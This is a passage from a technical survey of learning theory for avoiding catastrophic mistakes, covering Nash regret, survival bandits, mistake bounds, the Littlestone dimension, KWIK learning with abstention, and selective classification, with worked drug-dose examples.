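Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, also multiply payoffs, but for reasons of fairness. A *multi-armed bandit* is a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In one of their examples, the options are *k* drugs and each round is a new patient. A high average benefit can hide careless experiments on the first few patients, so Barman and colleagues judge the learner by the geometric mean of the patients' expected benefits. Their *Nash regret* is the best drug's average benefit, $\mu^*$, minus this geometric mean:

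$$\text{NR}_T = \mu^* - \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\mu_{I_t}]\Big)^{1/T},$$

where $I_t$ is the drug that patient *t* receives. If 999 patients each expect a benefit of 1 and one patient expects 0, the ordinary average is 0.999 but the geometric mean is 0.

For a fixed horizon *T*, the product of the payoffs and their geometric mean rank lists of payoffs identically. But regret differs greatly between the two measures, because taking the *T*-th root shrinks large differences. For example, a learner with a 1 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds has a geometric mean payoff of about 0.995, only 0.005 below perfect.

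Barman and colleagues prove that their algorithm's Nash regret is at most of order √(*k* log *T*/*T*). This goes to zero, but far too slowly to ensure survival. If the best option is perfectly safe and the Nash regret is 1/√*T*, the product of the payoffs is (1 − 1/√*T*)^*T*, or roughly one in 10¹⁴ for 1,000 rounds. To keep the product above a fixed positive number, the Nash regret must shrink about as fast as 1/*T*. Plaut and colleagues make the same comparison, saying that these bounds control the average chance of catastrophe, while their own bounds control the total.

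The algorithm shows the difference in purpose. It first chooses drugs at random for a number of rounds that grows roughly as √*T*, then favors drugs for which the estimated benefit plus a margin for uncertainty is high. Random choice gives every early patient an expected benefit of at least 1/*k* of the best drug's, which is fair in one sense. But if one of two drugs is always fatal, a learner that chooses at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten rounds without a death.

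Barman and colleagues also report that the standard upper confidence bound algorithm, which lacks this random phase, gives no meaningful guarantee for Nash regret. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025), whose subtitle calls the standard algorithm "(Nearly) All You Need," uses a framework to reexamine whether it can give one.

The score also depends on when one averages over the learner's random choices. Barman and colleagues average each patient's benefit first and then take the geometric mean. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) studies the reverse order, taking the geometric mean within each run and then averaging over runs, which can never give a higher score. Suppose one drug has a benefit of 1 and the other 0. If the learner tosses one coin to choose a drug for everybody, both methods give ½. If it tosses a separate coin for each patient, the first method still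 gives ½, but the second gives $2^{-T}$, because one unlucky toss reduces the whole run's score to zero. Survival also depends on how often the learner tosses. A learner that tosses one coin to choose between a safe action and a fatal one survives half the time, while a learner that tosses again every round almost certainly dies.

### Wealth and ruin

An investor's wealth is also a product, since each period multiplies it by a growth factor. Its logarithm is then a sum, which standard methods can handle. But Plaut and colleagues note that existing regret bounds for products of payoffs are only sublinear and assume the learner sees its payoff every round.

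A sublinear bound means much less for survival than for wealth. Suppose the logarithmic regret is log *T*. After 1,000 rounds, an investor has a thousandth of what the reference strategy would have. That is still a thousandfold gain if the reference strategy multiplied its money a millionfold. But a mentor's chance of survival cannot exceed 1, so a learner with the same regret has at most one chance in a thousand of surviving.

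Investors can also go bankrupt. Perotto and colleagues (2019), in *Open Problem*, propose a *survival bandit*, in which the learner starts with a budget, receives positive or negative rewards, and is ruined if the budget falls below zero. The goal is to earn as much as possible while keeping the probability of ruin low. One of their open questions is how to define regret for two goals.

In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou and colleagues (2022) split regret into the ordinary regret when no ruin occurs and the probability of ruin. They derive a lower bound on the probability of ruin and policies that match it. They then look for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy can earn more in one environment without earning less in another.

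Ruin differs from a sudden catastrophe because a large enough budget can absorb losses. Suppose a learner gains 1 point with probability 0.6 and loses 1 point otherwise in each round. If it starts with 10 points and plays forever, it is ruined with probability (2/3)¹¹, or about 1.2 percent. With 20 points, the probability falls to about 0.02 percent. The learner can also watch its budget and change course as the budget shrinks. A surgeon about to cut an artery has no such reserve, even after many successful operations.

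### Can a learner score perfectly by doing nothing?

If doing nothing is perfectly safe, a learner that always does nothing has a product of 1. In the dose example, withholding every dose would get a perfect score but help nobody. The objective does not include usefulness. In their 2025 slides, Plaut and colleagues list both maximizing reward and avoiding catastrophe as a goal for future work.

A defender can reply that the objective is meant for problems in which no action is known to be safe. For example, withholding a dose may kill a patient with a severe infection. A second reply comes from the later paper by Plaut and colleagues. Their learner never sees its payoffs, so its behavior cannot depend on them, and its guarantee must hold for every payoff function that fits the assumptions. A learner that always withholds treatment does not meet this requirement if some of those functions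 make withholding dangerous and the mentor would treat. They use this requirement to derive a guarantee of high reward, though they stress that avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment does not generally produce high reward there.

### What about harm after the first catastrophe?

The product also ignores everything that happens after the first catastrophe. Two treatment policies that each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe have the same product, even if one would harm a single patient and the other a thousand. A hospital would be right to prefer the first.

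This is reasonable if the first catastrophe ends the run, but not if more patients can still be harmed. For those cases, Plaut and colleagues suggest the additive regret, which one can read as the "total amount of irreversible damage" beyond what the mentor would cause. If each round's payoff is 1 minus the expected damage in that round, regardless of what happened earlier, then a regret of 0.01 means 0.01 units of extra expected damage over the whole run. Later harms count in full, and a serious injury can count for more than a minor one. Plaut and colleagues prove subconstant bounds for both this measure and the product, so a designer can count later harms and still have the guarantee.

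### What if the mentor fails too?

Regret measures how much worse the learner is than the mentor, so low regret guarantees little when the mentor is bad. A mentor with a risk of one in 1,000 per round has only about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Regret measured as the difference in survival probability is then at most 0.00005, even for a learner that causes a catastrophe immediately. That learner does have high regret under the logarithmic version, but a learner with zero regret still has only the mentor's tiny chance of survival. Likewise, a learner with zero additive regret may cause ten catastrophes if the mentor would cause ten.

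Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should use a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should build the application. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the learner's equals the learner's chance of catastrophe, so a bound on this regret limits that chance directly. But over a long run, a mentor who is almost always safe in each round is not enough, because even a tiny constant risk per round adds up.

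## How few mistakes can a learner make if it must always answer?

A constant risk per round adds up without limit, but some learners make no more mistakes after a fixed number. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, judged learners by that number. He studied the realizable setting, with a deterministic learner that must answer yes or no to every input. A *mistake bound* is a limit on the number of wrong answers that holds for every rule in the class, every sequence of inputs and every horizon, even if an adversary picks the inputs.

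In the dose example, the bound limits the total number of mistakes in both directions, so it also limits catastrophes, where the learner calls a harmful dose safe.

### The halving algorithm

The simplest learner with a mistake bound works for any finite class.

1. It keeps a list of the hypotheses in the version space.
2. When an input arrives, it counts how many hypotheses on the list give each answer, and it gives the majority's answer.
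3. When it learns the correct answer, it crosses off every hypothesis that got the input wrong.

Each time the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the hypotheses on the list were wrong, so at most half remain. The true rule always stays on the list, so after *m* mistakes the list has at least 1 hypothesis and at most |*H*|/2^*m*, where |*H*| is the size of the class. Therefore *m* is at most log₂|*H*|.

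For the 101 dose thresholds, log₂ 101 is about 6.66, so the learner makes at most 6 mistakes. It can really make all 6. Suppose no dose is safe, the learner breaks ties in favor of "safe", and the doses arrive in this order:

| Dose | Thresholds that make it safe | Thresholds that make it harmful | Thresholds left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 12 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
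| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The learner calls every one of these doses safe, so all six mistakes are catastrophes.

At any point in the run, the same argument limits how many more mistakes the learner can make. If dose 40 has turned out safe and dose 70 harmful, 30 possible thresholds remain, so the learner can make at most 4 more mistakes.

### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

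The size of the class can be a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. Suppose exactly one of 100 vials is contaminated. There are 100 hypotheses, so the halving bound is 6. But a learner that calls each vial clean until it meets the contaminated one makes only one mistake, because that mistake reveals which vial is contaminated. Littlestone gives an example of the same kind.

A better measure is based on the *mistake tree*, an adversary's plan for forcing mistakes. Each branching point holds an input, with one branch for each possible answer, and each path ends at a hypothesis that agrees with every answer along it. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) illustrates the idea with a class of four thresholds, 1 to 4. One tree starts with dose 3. If dose 3 is harmful, the threshold is 1 or 2, and the next input is dose 2,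 which tells them apart. If dose 3 is safe, the threshold is 3 or 4, and the next input is dose 4.

The adversary gives dose 3, declares the learner's answer wrong, follows the matching branch and repeats this with the next dose. The learner has now made two mistakes, and one threshold still fits both of the adversary's answers, so the adversary has kept to the rules. The *Littlestone dimension* is the depth of the deepest such tree whose paths all have the same length. If the dimension is *d*, the adversary can force *d* mistakes from any deterministic learner.

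Littlestone's *Standard Optimal Algorithm* never makes more than *d* mistakes. It differs from halving only in how it chooses its answer. For each possible answer, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the version space that would remain if that answer were correct, then gives the answer with the larger dimension.

Suppose the current version space has dimension *d*. The two possible remainders cannot both have dimension *d*, because joining their trees under the current input would then give a tree of depth *d* + 1, so the smaller dimension is at most *d* − 1. The learner always predicts the label that leaves the larger-dimensional remainder, so a mistake leaves it with the other one. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least 1, and at dimension 0 the remaining hypotheses agree on every input.

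Halving can make more mistakes than the Standard Optimal Algorithm. Littlestone constructs a class of nine rules in which five answer "no" to a certain input and four answer "yes". If the correct answer is "no", the five remaining rules are as easy to learn as the contaminated vial, so a learner can limit itself to one more mistake. If the correct answer is "yes", the four remaining rules disagree in every possible way about two other inputs, so the learner can make two more. Halving follows the majority and says "no", so it can make three mistakes in total. The Standard Optimal Algorithm says "yes" and makes at most two.

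### Exact values and the cost of computing them

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, calculate the dimension exactly for several simple classes. For *c* thresholds it is log₂ *c* rounded down, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 6 mistakes in the dose example. They also cover drugs for which the safe doses form an interval, as when too little is as dangerous as too much. For 100 doses, their formulas give these values:

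| Safe doses | Hypotheses | Halving bound | Exact dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doses up to a threshold | 101 | 6 | 6 |
| At most one interval | 5,051 | 12 | 11 |
| At most two intervals | 4,087,976 | 21 | 19 |

A natural way to learn an interval is to call every dose unsafe until one turns out to be safe, and then search for the two ends. On 100 doses, an adversary can force this learner to make 12 mistakes, one more than necessary. A learner that guarantees at most 11 must therefore sometimes call a dose safe before it has seen a safe one. Minimizing total mistakes can require this risk, which a learner designed only to avoid catastrophic mistakes would not take. The optimal learner also does worse in ordinary conditions. When Daga and Ramu used random intervals on 4,095 points and presented the points in random order, the optimal learner averaged 10.96 mistakes, compared with 8.04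 for the natural learner, although its worst case is 22 mistakes and the natural learner's is 23.

For an arbitrary class, computing the Littlestone dimension is hard, so the Standard Optimal Algorithm is often impractical. Littlestone's main algorithm, Winnow, is faster but can make more mistakes. Suppose a treatment harms anyone who has at least one of 3 unknown risk factors out of 1,000 candidates. Halving would make at most 27 mistakes but would have to track about 167 million possible sets of at most 3 factors. Winnow keeps one weight per factor, starting at 1, and predicts harm when the weights of a patient's factors add up to more than 500. After a missed harm, it doubles the weights of that patient's factors, and after a false alarm it sets them to zero. It makes at most 61 mistakes, and with a million candidate factors the limit rises only to 121.

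### Why the bound cannot be zero

A limit of six mistakes is attractive for safety because it holds however many patients the learner sees. But the adversary can force all six. As long as two hypotheses disagree on some input, the adversary can present that input and declare the learner's answer wrong. A mistake bound of zero is therefore possible only if all the hypotheses agree on every input, which leaves nothing to learn. The learner can't avoid these mistakes because it must always answer. If it could abstain, it could decline the inputs on which its hypotheses disagree.

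Randomizing its answers helps the learner somewhat if the adversary must fix the correct answer before seeing the learner's coin toss. Daga and Ramu show that on the 101 thresholds, the best randomized learner makes about 3.29 mistakes on average in the worst case. But even a bound of six mistakes gives little protection if a single mistake could be catastrophic, because an adversary can make at least one mistake very likely. The class has a mistake tree of depth 6, and the adversary can choose a path through it by tossing a fair coin at each step. Any learner then has a one-half chance of being right at each step, so its chance of making no mistakes in six steps is 1/64.

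The bound also doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. Littlestone points out that the adversary can repeat one input as often as it likes before moving on to inputs the learner does not yet know how to handle. A learner that sees dose 1 a million times will have an excellent record but may still make five or six mistakes, because only evidence that rules out hypotheses reduces the number it can still make.

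### Thresholds on a continuous scale

Measuring doses more finely raises the Littlestone dimension slowly, to 9 for 1,000 doses and 19 for a million. But if the dose and the threshold can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, even though the VC dimension is still 1. The adversary starts with dose ½, declares the learner wrong, and then does the same at the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still lie. It can continue for any number of rounds, because some threshold always fits all the answers it has given.

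Randomized learners do no better. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) describes an adversary that presents one midpoint after another and chooses each correct answer by tossing a fair coin. Every learner is wrong about half the time, even though some threshold gives the correct answer at every point.

This adversary needs extraordinary precision. After 30 mistakes, the range in doubt is less than a billionth of the whole. Smoothed inputs take that precision away, since the chance that an input lands in a range of length *g* is then at most *g*/σ. Suppose the learner calls a dose safe if it lies in the lower half of the range in doubt. Each mistake at least halves the range, so after *n* mistakes its length is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Another mistake requires another input in that range, so

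$$P(\text{more than } n \text{ mistakes in } T \text{ rounds}) \le \frac{T \, 2^{-n}}{\sigma}.$$

With σ = 1/10, the learner makes at most 30 mistakes in a million rounds with more than 99 percent probability, and at most 40 in a billion. Halving σ adds only one mistake to each limit. This helps explain why, as *Online Learning* (2011) shows, exponentially small random noise in the adversary's inputs is enough to make thresholds learnable.

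Even with smoothing, the expected number of mistakes grows with the number of rounds, *T*. If the threshold and all the inputs are independent uniform draws, the best learner makes on average about 7 mistakes in a million rounds and 10 in a billion, and the average keeps growing like half the natural logarithm of *T*. Rounding doses to whole units restores the limit of 6, provided safety depends only on the rounded dose.

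Similar results hold for other classes. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) proves regret bounds that depend on the VC dimension and another measure of the class's complexity, but not on the Littlestone dimension. According to *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (2024), every class with a finite VC dimension *v* has regret of order at most √(*Tv*) log(*T*/σ) under smoothed inputs, a bound that still grows with *T*.

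### What if no hypothesis is right?

Every finite mistake bound so far assumes the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, an adversary can keep presenting a dose with unpredictable effects, and the learner will keep making mistakes. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz therefore bound the learner's regret instead in *Agnostic Online Learning*.

Even low regret is impossible if the correct answer may depend on the learner's prediction. If a class has only two rules, "always safe" and "always harmful", and the correct answer is always the opposite of the learner's prediction, the learner makes *T* mistakes in *T* rounds, while the better rule makes at most *T*/2. So Ben-David and colleagues require the environment to fix each answer before it sees the prediction, and they let the learner randomize.

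Halving would soon cross off every hypothesis, so the learner uses weights. Each hypothesis starts with weight 1 and loses a fixed fraction of its weight whenever it is wrong. The learner predicts "safe" with probability equal to the share of the total weight on hypotheses that classify the dose as safe. With a suitable fraction, its expected regret is at most √(½ *T* ln|*H*|). For an infinite class with a finite Littlestone dimension *d*, a similar method gives a bound with *d* ln *T* in place of ln|*H*|.

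No learner can do much better, because the adversary can force a regret of about √(*dT*/8). It divides the run into *d* blocks and repeats a single input throughout each one, taking the inputs from a path in a mistake tree. It chooses each answer with a fair coin, so the learner gets half of them wrong on average. But in each block one answer comes up more often by chance, and some hypothesis gives the more common answer in every block, so it makes fewer mistakes than the learner does on average. For the dose example, the best achievable regret is therefore between about 870 and 1,520 for a million rounds, and between about 27,000 and 48,000 for a billion.

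Regret comes on top of the mistakes that the best rule makes. If the best rule makes at most *M* mistakes and the learner knows *M* in advance, it can keep its expected total to at most

$$M + \sqrt{2M \ln|H|} + \ln|H|.$$

Suppose the best threshold is wrong for 1 percent of patients. In a million rounds, *M* is 10,000 and the limit is about 10,309. Nearly all of these mistakes come from the best threshold, so better learning could not prevent them. A richer class might contain a better rule, such as one that also uses the patient's age, but it would usually have a larger Littlestone dimension.

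A finite count does survive if a perfect rule exists and only the feedback is unreliable. Suppose each reported answer is wrong independently with probability at most γ, where γ is below ½. Ben-David and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes, judged against the truth, is then at most

$$\frac{\ln|H|}{1 - 2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

With γ = 0.25 and the 101 thresholds, this is about 34 for any horizon, even though the feedback may be wrong 250,000 times in a million rounds. The result is relevant when a faulty monitor misreports what happened to patients. It does not apply if the reports are accurate and a quarter of patients really do react differently, because the best threshold then makes a real mistake on each of those 250,000 exceptions.

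## Can a learner avoid all mistakes by saying "I don't know"?

A learner that says "I don't know" whenever its hypotheses disagree can avoid the mistakes that an adversary would otherwise force. But a learner that always said "I don't know" would make no mistakes either, so a useful guarantee must also limit how often it abstains.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) proposed a guarantee of this kind in *Knows What It Knows* and called it *KWIK* learning, after the paper's title. The learner knows the hypothesis class, and an adversary picks the true rule from it. Each round then has four steps.

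1. The adversary picks an input.
2. The learner predicts the output or says "I don't know".
3. If the learner predicts, it must be within ε of the correct output. A single prediction outside this margin makes the whole run a failure.
4. If the learner says "I don't know", it observes the correct output, possibly with noise. After a prediction it observes nothing.

The chance of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of abstentions must have a limit that holds for every horizon and input order. The margin ε is useful for numerical outputs, such as costs. For a yes-or-no question without noise, the learner's answer must be correct.

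Saying "I don't know" in this model amounts to asking a question and getting an answer. In the dose example, a laboratory or an expert would have to tell the learner whether the dose it declined to judge was safe. If the only way to find out were to give the dose to a patient, the learner could not abstain safely and still learn.

Li and colleagues point out that any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner if it guesses whenever it would have abstained, because it then makes at most one mistake for each abstention it replaces. So a class with no finite mistake bound, such as thresholds on a continuous scale, has no finite limit on abstentions either.

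### Predicting only when every hypothesis agrees

For a finite class without noise, Li and colleagues give a simple method called the *enumeration algorithm*. The learner checks what each hypothesis in the version space predicts for the new input. If they all agree, the learner outputs that prediction. Otherwise, it says "I don't know", observes the correct output, and removes every hypothesis that got it wrong.

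The true rule always stays in the version space, so any answer that all its hypotheses agree on must be correct. Whenever the learner abstains, at least two hypotheses disagree, so the correct output rules out at least one of them. Since the true rule is never ruled out, the learner abstains at most |*H*| − 1 times, where |*H*| is the number of hypotheses in the class.

On any sequence of inputs, a learner that may never make a mistake must abstain whenever two remaining hypotheses disagree. Either hypothesis could be the true rule, and any prediction would be wrong under one of them.

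The limit is much larger than the halving algorithm's log₂|*H*| mistakes because the enumeration algorithm abstains even when only one hypothesis disagrees with the rest, and the answer may eliminate only that hypothesis.

The learner also never abstains twice on the same input, because after the first time every remaining hypothesis gives the correct answer there. It therefore abstains at most once for each possible input. Li and colleagues illustrate both limits with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With 10 patrons there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker. A learner that memorized the result for each group might abstain 1,024 times, while the enumeration algorithm abstains at most 89 times.

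### How many abstentions do particular classes need?

Suppose every dose up to 100 is safe and the doses arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. Before dose 1, the learner cannot rule out a threshold of 0, so it abstains. It then learns that dose 1 is safe, which rules out only that threshold. Dose 2 rules out only the threshold of 1, and so on up to dose 100. The learner abstains 100 times, which is |*H*| − 1.

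In this order, the threshold assumption doesn't reduce the number of abstentions. A learner that assumed nothing about how doses relate to one another would also abstain 100 times, once for each dose. The halving algorithm would call each new dose safe and make at most one mistake, but that mistake, on the first harmful dose, would be a catastrophe.

On the sequence of doses where halving makes six catastrophic mistakes, however, the enumeration algorithm abstains six times and makes no mistakes. If each of the 100 doses arrives once in random order and the threshold is 50, it abstains about 9 times on average.

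The contaminated vial example shows a larger gap in the worst case. A learner that must always answer makes only one mistake, but with *N* vials, a learner that may never err abstains up to *N* − 1 times, because each clean vial rules out only itself. Allowing a small chance of failure, δ, helps only a little. With 100 vials and δ = 0.05, a learner could pick 5 vials at random and assume they are clean, but this lowers the worst case only from 99 abstentions to 94.

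A learner may also need exponentially more abstentions than mistakes. Suppose a treatment is safe only for patients who meet every condition on an unknown list, drawn from *n* yes-or-no traits. A learner that says "unsafe" when uncertain makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, because each mistake reveals a safe patient and removes at least one condition from the list it is considering. Li and colleagues report that a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ abstentions for such a class, since it must also learn from the unsafe patients. With 40 traits, these bounds are 41 mistakes and roughly a million abstentions, ignoring constant factors.

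Linear functions are much easier. Suppose the cost of a mixture is the sum of the amounts of its *n* ingredients, each multiplied by an unknown price. Once the learner knows the cost of some mixtures, it can work out the cost of any linear combination of them. For example, if a mixture of one unit of A and one unit of B costs 5, and one unit of A costs 2, then one unit of B must cost 3. The learner has to abstain only when a mixture is linearly independent of the earlier ones. This can happen at most *n* times, even though the class is infinite, because each abstention removes one dimension from the set of possible prices.

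| Class | Mistakes if it must always answer | Abstentions if it must never err |
|---|---|---|
| 101 dose thresholds | 6 | 100 |
| One contaminated vial among *N* | 1 | *N* − 1 |
| Unknown list of conditions on *n* traits | at most *n* + 1 | may be of order $2^{n/2}$ |
| Linear functions of *n* quantities, without noise | *n* | *n* |

The number of abstentions can be small for other infinite classes too. If the learner must predict the distance from each input to an unknown point in the plane, three abstentions are enough. The first distance puts the point on a circle, the second usually leaves two candidates, and the distance from a third input off the line through the first two identifies the point. The learner can give some reliable answers before it knows the whole function. With two candidates left, it can answer for any input equally far from both.

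### What if the inputs come from a fixed distribution?

These limits assume that an adversary may choose the inputs in the least helpful order. If each input is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, the same rule of answering only when every hypothesis agrees can do much better. It can even handle thresholds on a continuous scale. In round *t*, the learner is uncertain only if the new dose is the closest so far to the threshold from its own side, which happens with probability at most 2/*t*. Over a million rounds, the learner makes no mistakes and abstains fewer than 29 times on average.

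In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) studied an earlier form of this idea. After seeing labeled examples from a fixed but unknown distribution, their learner produces a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The learner is *reliable* if the program never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". It is *probably almost always useful* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. A learner whose program always answers "I don't know" is reliable but useless, so they require both properties.

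A learner that can say "I don't know" can be taught complicated rules in stages. One example is a simplified version of the American tax rules on who counts as a dependent. A teacher first supplies examples of simpler ideas, such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college", and then of rules that combine them. At each stage, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples. If the formulas for an earlier idea disagree about a new example, the learner discards that example, so an error about one idea cannot spread to the next. The final program might say "I don't know" about a great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, but it would not misclassify her.

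El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked how much a classifier can answer if it must never be wrong. They call the probability that it answers a new input its *coverage*. They prove that no strategy with a guarantee of zero errors can have higher coverage than one that answers exactly when every hypothesis in the version space agrees. After *m* training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, its coverage is at least

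$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\left((\ln 2)\min(|H|, |X|) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where |*X*| is the number of possible inputs.

For the 101 thresholds and 100 doses, with δ = 0.05, the general formula guarantees coverage of at least 92.8 percent after 1,000 examples and 99.3 percent after 10,000. A direct calculation for thresholds gives about 99.3 percent after 1,000 examples, because the learner is uncertain only about doses between the largest it knows to be safe and the smallest it knows to be harmful. But El-Yaniv and Wiener use a class like the contaminated vials to show that no formula for all finite classes can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor.

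For infinite classes, even a fixed distribution may not help. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider two arcs that bulge toward each other, separated by a straight line that is the true boundary. However many points the learner has seen on the arcs, some line that fits them all would put the next new point on the wrong side. The learner therefore has to decline every new input, although the VC dimension of lines in the plane is only 3. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that coverage approaches 100 percent as the number of examples grows if the data come from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.

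For linear boundaries, the learner can check for agreement without listing infinitely many hypotheses. It adds the new input to its examples, once labelled "yes" and once labelled "no", and tests each time whether a linear boundary could separate the examples. If both labels are possible, it says "I don't know", and if only one is, it answers with that label.

The fixed distribution affects only how often these classifiers answer. If a hospital starts to see a different kind of patient, the classifier may say "I don't know" far more often, but its other answers remain correct as long as the true rule is in the class. A classifier that declines only when its estimated confidence is low lacks this guarantee, because its estimated confidence may be high on an input where the hypotheses disagree.

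### What does noise do to the guarantee?

One observation no longer settles anything if the output is random. The simplest case that Li and colleagues consider is a biased coin, where the learner has to predict the probability *p* of heads. It abstains for the first *n* rounds, watches the tosses, and then always predicts the fraction that came up heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this fraction is more than ε away from *p* is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. To bring this down to δ, the learner needs

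$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With δ = 0.05, it abstains 185 times for ε = 0.1 and about 1.84 million times for ε = 0.001. For rare harms, this formula requires more abstentions than necessary because it also covers coins that are close to fair. 3,000 trials without harm are enough to put a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 0.001 on the probability of harm.

With noise, the learner predicts the chance of harm rather than whether the next patient will come to harm. A forecast of 2 percent can be accurate while 2 in every 100 patients suffer harm, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable. The learner also cannot make δ zero, because a coin that nearly always comes up tails might come up heads many times in a row.

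The limit on abstentions rises more for harder classes. For linear functions of *n* quantities, the limit that Li and colleagues report rises from *n* to about $n^3/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If we also ignore constants, the limit for 10 quantities and ε = 0.1 rises from 10 abstentions to 10 million.

### Why did reinforcement learning want this model?

A reinforcement learner has to decide when to use what it has learned and when to try something new. Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses among three routes to find the cheapest. Three numbers describe each stretch of road, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights the agent doesn't know.

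The agent first takes the middle route. Four of its stretches are described by (1, 1, 1) and cost 3 each, and one is described by (1, 0, 0) and costs 1, for a total of 13. An ordinary method might fit these costs with the weights (1, 1, 1) and estimate that the other two routes cost 14 each. The agent would then take the middle route forever, although the top route costs 12.

A KWIK learner can tell which costs follow from its observations. The bottom route contains a stretch described by (0, 1, 1), which must cost 3 − 1 = 2, so the learner knows that this route costs 14. The top route contains stretches described by (0, 0, 1), whose cost it cannot work out. The agent assumes for now that these stretches cost 0, tries the top route, and finds that they do. Every trip either takes the cheapest route or reveals the cost of a stretch whose description is linearly independent of those already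 observed, so the agent takes a worse route at most three times.

Algorithms such as Rmax apply the same idea to Markov decision processes. They treat the probability of each next state as a separate coin and keep track of which probabilities they have estimated accurately. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 probabilities to learn. If ε = 0.1 and the overall δ is 0.05, each estimate may fail with probability at most 0.05/40,000. By the formula above, each coin then needs 715 observations instead of 185, so the learner abstains at most 28.6 million times in total. An agent's actions affect which states it sees next, so its inputs do not come from a fixed distribution, and the limit therefore has to hold even for inputs chosen by an adversary.

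In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison describe an agent that treats "I don't know" as a reason to explore. When its model cannot predict what an action will do, the agent plans as if the action led to a state that gives the maximum reward forever, which draws it toward actions whose effects it cannot predict. If the action turns out to be bad, the agent learns this and has one fewer unknown to explore. The number of poor steps stays polynomial in the size of the problem.

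An agent that assumes the best about what it doesn't know is the opposite of cautious. In the dose example, it would give a patient an untested dose. The KWIK learner inside the agent makes no wrong prediction, because it said "I don't know", but the patient may still die. The learner's guarantee limits only wrong predictions, and the agent gets its answers by acting rather than by asking. In Hutter's Heaven or Hell problem, a single exploratory step may cause irreversible disaster.

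An agent could instead treat unknown actions as the worst possible, but if it works alone it may never learn which of them are good. Walsh and colleagues add a teacher who can show it. Before each episode, the agent reports how much reward it expects. The teacher gives a demonstration only if this estimate is sufficiently below what the teacher would earn, and otherwise leaves the agent to explore. An overconfident agent therefore has to learn from its own mistakes. This saves the teacher's time when mistakes are recoverable, but if a mistake could do irreparable harm, the agent most needs someone to step in when it is overconfident.

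### What if the true rule is not in the class?

The guarantee of no mistakes depends on realizability. Suppose the learner assumes that every dose up to some threshold is safe, but too little of the drug is also dangerous, and only doses from 30 to 70 are safe. The learner asks about dose 50 and learns that it is safe. It concludes that every smaller dose is safe too, so it calls dose 10 safe without asking. It makes this catastrophic mistake every time dose 10 arrives, even if that happens a million times.

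The learner cannot correct this error in the KWIK model, because it observes nothing after a prediction. For yes-or-no questions, the enumeration algorithm cannot even discover that its hypothesis class is wrong. It asks only when its remaining hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them is consistent with either answer. A learner that saw the correct answer every round would detect the contradiction as soon as dose 10 harmed somebody.

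The learner also cannot avoid mistakes by abstaining without limit. Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even if the true rule is outside the class, although they do not expect accurate predictions in that case.

A designer who is unsure which class contains the true function can combine several classes. Li and colleagues run one KWIK learner for each class, and the combined learner predicts only if every learner makes the same prediction. Otherwise it abstains, observes the correct output, and discards any learner that predicted something else. Without noise, the combined learner for *k* classes abstains at most *k* − 1 times more than the sum of the individual learners' abstention limits. For instance, suppose one learner assumes that the output is the distance to an unknown point on a line, and another assumes that it is a linear function of the input. After seeing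 outputs of 2 at input 2 and 4 at input 8, they predict 3 and 5/3 for input 1. Because they disagree, the combined learner abstains. It then observes 3 and discards the linear learner.

This helps only if one of the classes contains the correct rule. With 100 doses, a designer could guarantee that by allowing every possible way to sort them into safe and harmful, and the learner would still abstain at most once per dose. But if safety also depends on age, weight and a dozen other traits, there are far too many combinations to ask about each one.

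Li and colleagues left the unrealizable case as an open problem. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) studies this case by allowing the best model in the class to differ somewhat from the real environment. It shows that an efficient learner in this setting still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

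A small example suggests one reason. Suppose the output is *w* times the input, with *w* unknown. If this formula is exact, an output of 0.03 at input 0.1 means *w* is 0.3. If it may be off by 0.01 at any input, *w* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. The learner still can't predict the output at input 1 to within 0.05, so it has to abstain again.

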